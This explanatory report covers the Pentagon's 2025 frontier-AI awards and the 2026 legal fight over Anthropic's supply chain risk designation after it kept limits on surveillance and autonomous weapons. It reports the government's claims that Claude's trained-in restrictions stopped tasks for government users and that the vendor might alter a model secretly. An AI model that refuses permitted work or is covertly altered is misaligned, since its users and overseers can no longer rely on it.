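So the companies probably did not sign mainly for the immediate income. They seem to have wanted a way into a very large market. OpenAI used its award to launch a government program, and its announcement said the company was "just getting started" with such work. Other deals from the same summer fit this explanation. In August 2025, the government's central purchasing agency announced that OpenAI would sell ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for the first year (GSA, 2025), which makes sense if OpenAI expected them to remain customers. A later GSA agreement offers agencies discounted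 access, priced by usage.

The CDAO had its own reasons to favor a large dollar figure. Breaking Defense noted that the office had important vacancies in June 2025 and was rumored to face cuts or a merger. The outlet wrote that running a major contract would help the office survive but would not guarantee it.

### Did the awards lead to larger sales?

The department's list for 16 June 2025, which includes OpenAI's agreement, also includes a larger purchase that grew out of a prototype. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton received a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners. The department awarded the contract without competition because it followed from a prototype agreement, and immediately obligated $30.4 million, about 15 times what it gave OpenAI that day.

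Technology investors probably find Palantir the most attractive example. It got about $2 million early on from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm. It has since received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department, and its defense revenue grew by an average of 50% a year over the past decade, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But Palantir is one success picked in hindsight. It took almost two decades to become profitable, and many companies with a small Pentagon contract never get a large one.

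The evidence that the four AI companies gained access to the Pentagon is stronger than the evidence that they earned revenue from it. The Intercept reported that the 2025 prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own generative AI platform, has also grown very quickly. It had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). But user numbers are weak evidence of how much the companies were paid, particularly when companies have offered their products to the government at token prices.

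It is also hard to know how much the 2025 awards contributed to later sales. Of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, five had not received one of the four awards: Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Anthropic, which had received one, was left out. The awards may still have given OpenAI, Google and xAI a head start, since their engineers had already spent months working with the department.

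The four frontier AI companies received $8 million at signing. By comparison, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI firms with CDAO awards, or with large stakes in companies that had them, had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year. The $8 million is about 0.14% of that. Larger sales may well follow, and some may already have happened without being made public.

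## The dispute over permitted military uses, 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract it uses to buy AI services. Such a term lets the department use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits from the vendor. The order appeared in a new AI strategy, in a passage on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism."

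Officials had wanted the same thing from Anthropic for months. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to offer Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions. The fullest public account of the talks is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of the lawsuits that followed.

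Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. Its policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations. But the company kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches a weapon by itself.

### The February ultimatum

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin described the private exchanges as respectful throughout. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch vendors if it decided Anthropic did not suit its needs.

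Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

They met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

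Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." That would have covered even uses of Claude unrelated to military work, such as a parts supplier's payroll.

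### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Two of its stated limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, closely resemble the limits the department was punishing Anthropic for.

Critics explained this by arguing that OpenAI's limits only restated existing law, which would leave the department free to do anything legal. In March, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, but critics were not satisfied because that wording also refers to applicable law. If they are right, the department gave up very little. Amodei took a similar view in a memo to his employees, which leaked a few days later, and called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the department's business to OpenAI.

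### What each side argued

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a software vendor should not have a veto. Michael gave two examples in court filings. He said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December to expect to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive later asked another contractor, during an active operation, about the use of Claude in it.

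The first example is more troubling, if accurate, because a commander can't run an operation that depends on a company answering the phone. The second is weaker because the record does not show what worried the executive, Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, put its case more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. This is a real problem once a model is built into classified systems. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, so it could not have changed vendors during a crisis.

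Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law did not anticipate software that can combine huge numbers of records about ordinary people, so a use can be legal and still amount to mass surveillance. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude is not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, given the consequences of a mistake.

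The reliability argument seems the stronger reason for a vendor to set limits, because the developer knows a great deal about how its model fails. The surveillance argument is mostly a complaint about the law, which would naturally be for Congress to fix. But a company need not sell a product for a use it considers dangerous while it waits for Congress to act.

None of this settles whether the department could lawfully blacklist Anthropic. Nobody in the litigation disputed that it could choose another vendor.

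### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes with similar wording. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the determinations applied to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. On 9 March, Anthropic sued over the use of each statute in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
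| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

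On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's public order and the § 3252 designation. But on 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude while both cases went ahead.

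### The San Francisco ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations.

Anthropic submitted evidence that once Claude is running on a military system, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government offered nothing to rebut this. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and cloud providers test before approving. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

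The government then raised a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. This fear has some basis, since testing might miss such a change. But as Lin pointed out, Anthropic could not have removed the fear by signing, so it weakens the claim that the dispute was only about a contract term.

Lin found that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric." She also relied on officials' later conduct, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working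 with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

She also found statutory problems. An American company bargaining openly over a contract did not fit § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The law requires the department to find that no milder measures are reasonably available, but the record did not show which ones it had considered. Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

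More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The same three D.C. Circuit judges heard the other case on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach." The judges split the same way in September.

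Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over a military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk.

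Whether that risk fits § 4713 depends largely on the meaning of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that the law targets people with hostile aims. The majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, to skillfully arrange, operate or control. It held that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk.

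Henderson concluded from the same list of verbs and the law's history that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would count as a supply chain risk, even if both sides had written the restriction into the contract.

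Her reading fits the whole text better, since "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. The majority's strongest counterargument is that § 4713 covers "any person," while the older law covers only "an adversary." That difference could also explain why one designation survived and the other did not.

It cannot explain the disagreement about free speech. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and that the department acted only after the company refused a term it considered essential. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same timeline, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without penalty and the department acted only after the quarrel became public. Timing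 alone can't settle the disagreement, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's account, while Hegseth's repeated demand for access "for every lawful purpose" supports the majority's. Henderson did not address the question.

The unpredictability that worried the judges is a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude. It is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude away from lethal decisions, and it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

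### Employees, former officials and other critics

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, Thayer's, for the department. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. The objections therefore came from well beyond the company's usual allies, though the number of briefs is little guide to the legal merits.

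CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argued that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law authorizes.

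### What replaced Claude

The department's May 2026 agreements for classified networks left Anthropic out. Hegseth's January order implies that they include an "any lawful use" term, but the department did not publish their full text.

GenAI.mil, which handles everyday work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. The platform, which Anthropic had been negotiating to join, then had models from all three of the other companies that won awards in 2025.

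Removing Claude took longer. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told units to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. That month the department said it had stopped using them, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

### Appeals and the fate of the 2025 agreement

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

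In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

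Sources conflict on whether Anthropic's 2025 agreement remains in force. The Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with the company after the designation. But according to Lin's order, the government argued as late as the summer that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. She attributed that to her injunction. The public contracts entry predates the dispute, so it does not settle the question. Even if the agreement still formally exists, the department can hardly order more work under it while the § 4713 exclusion stands.
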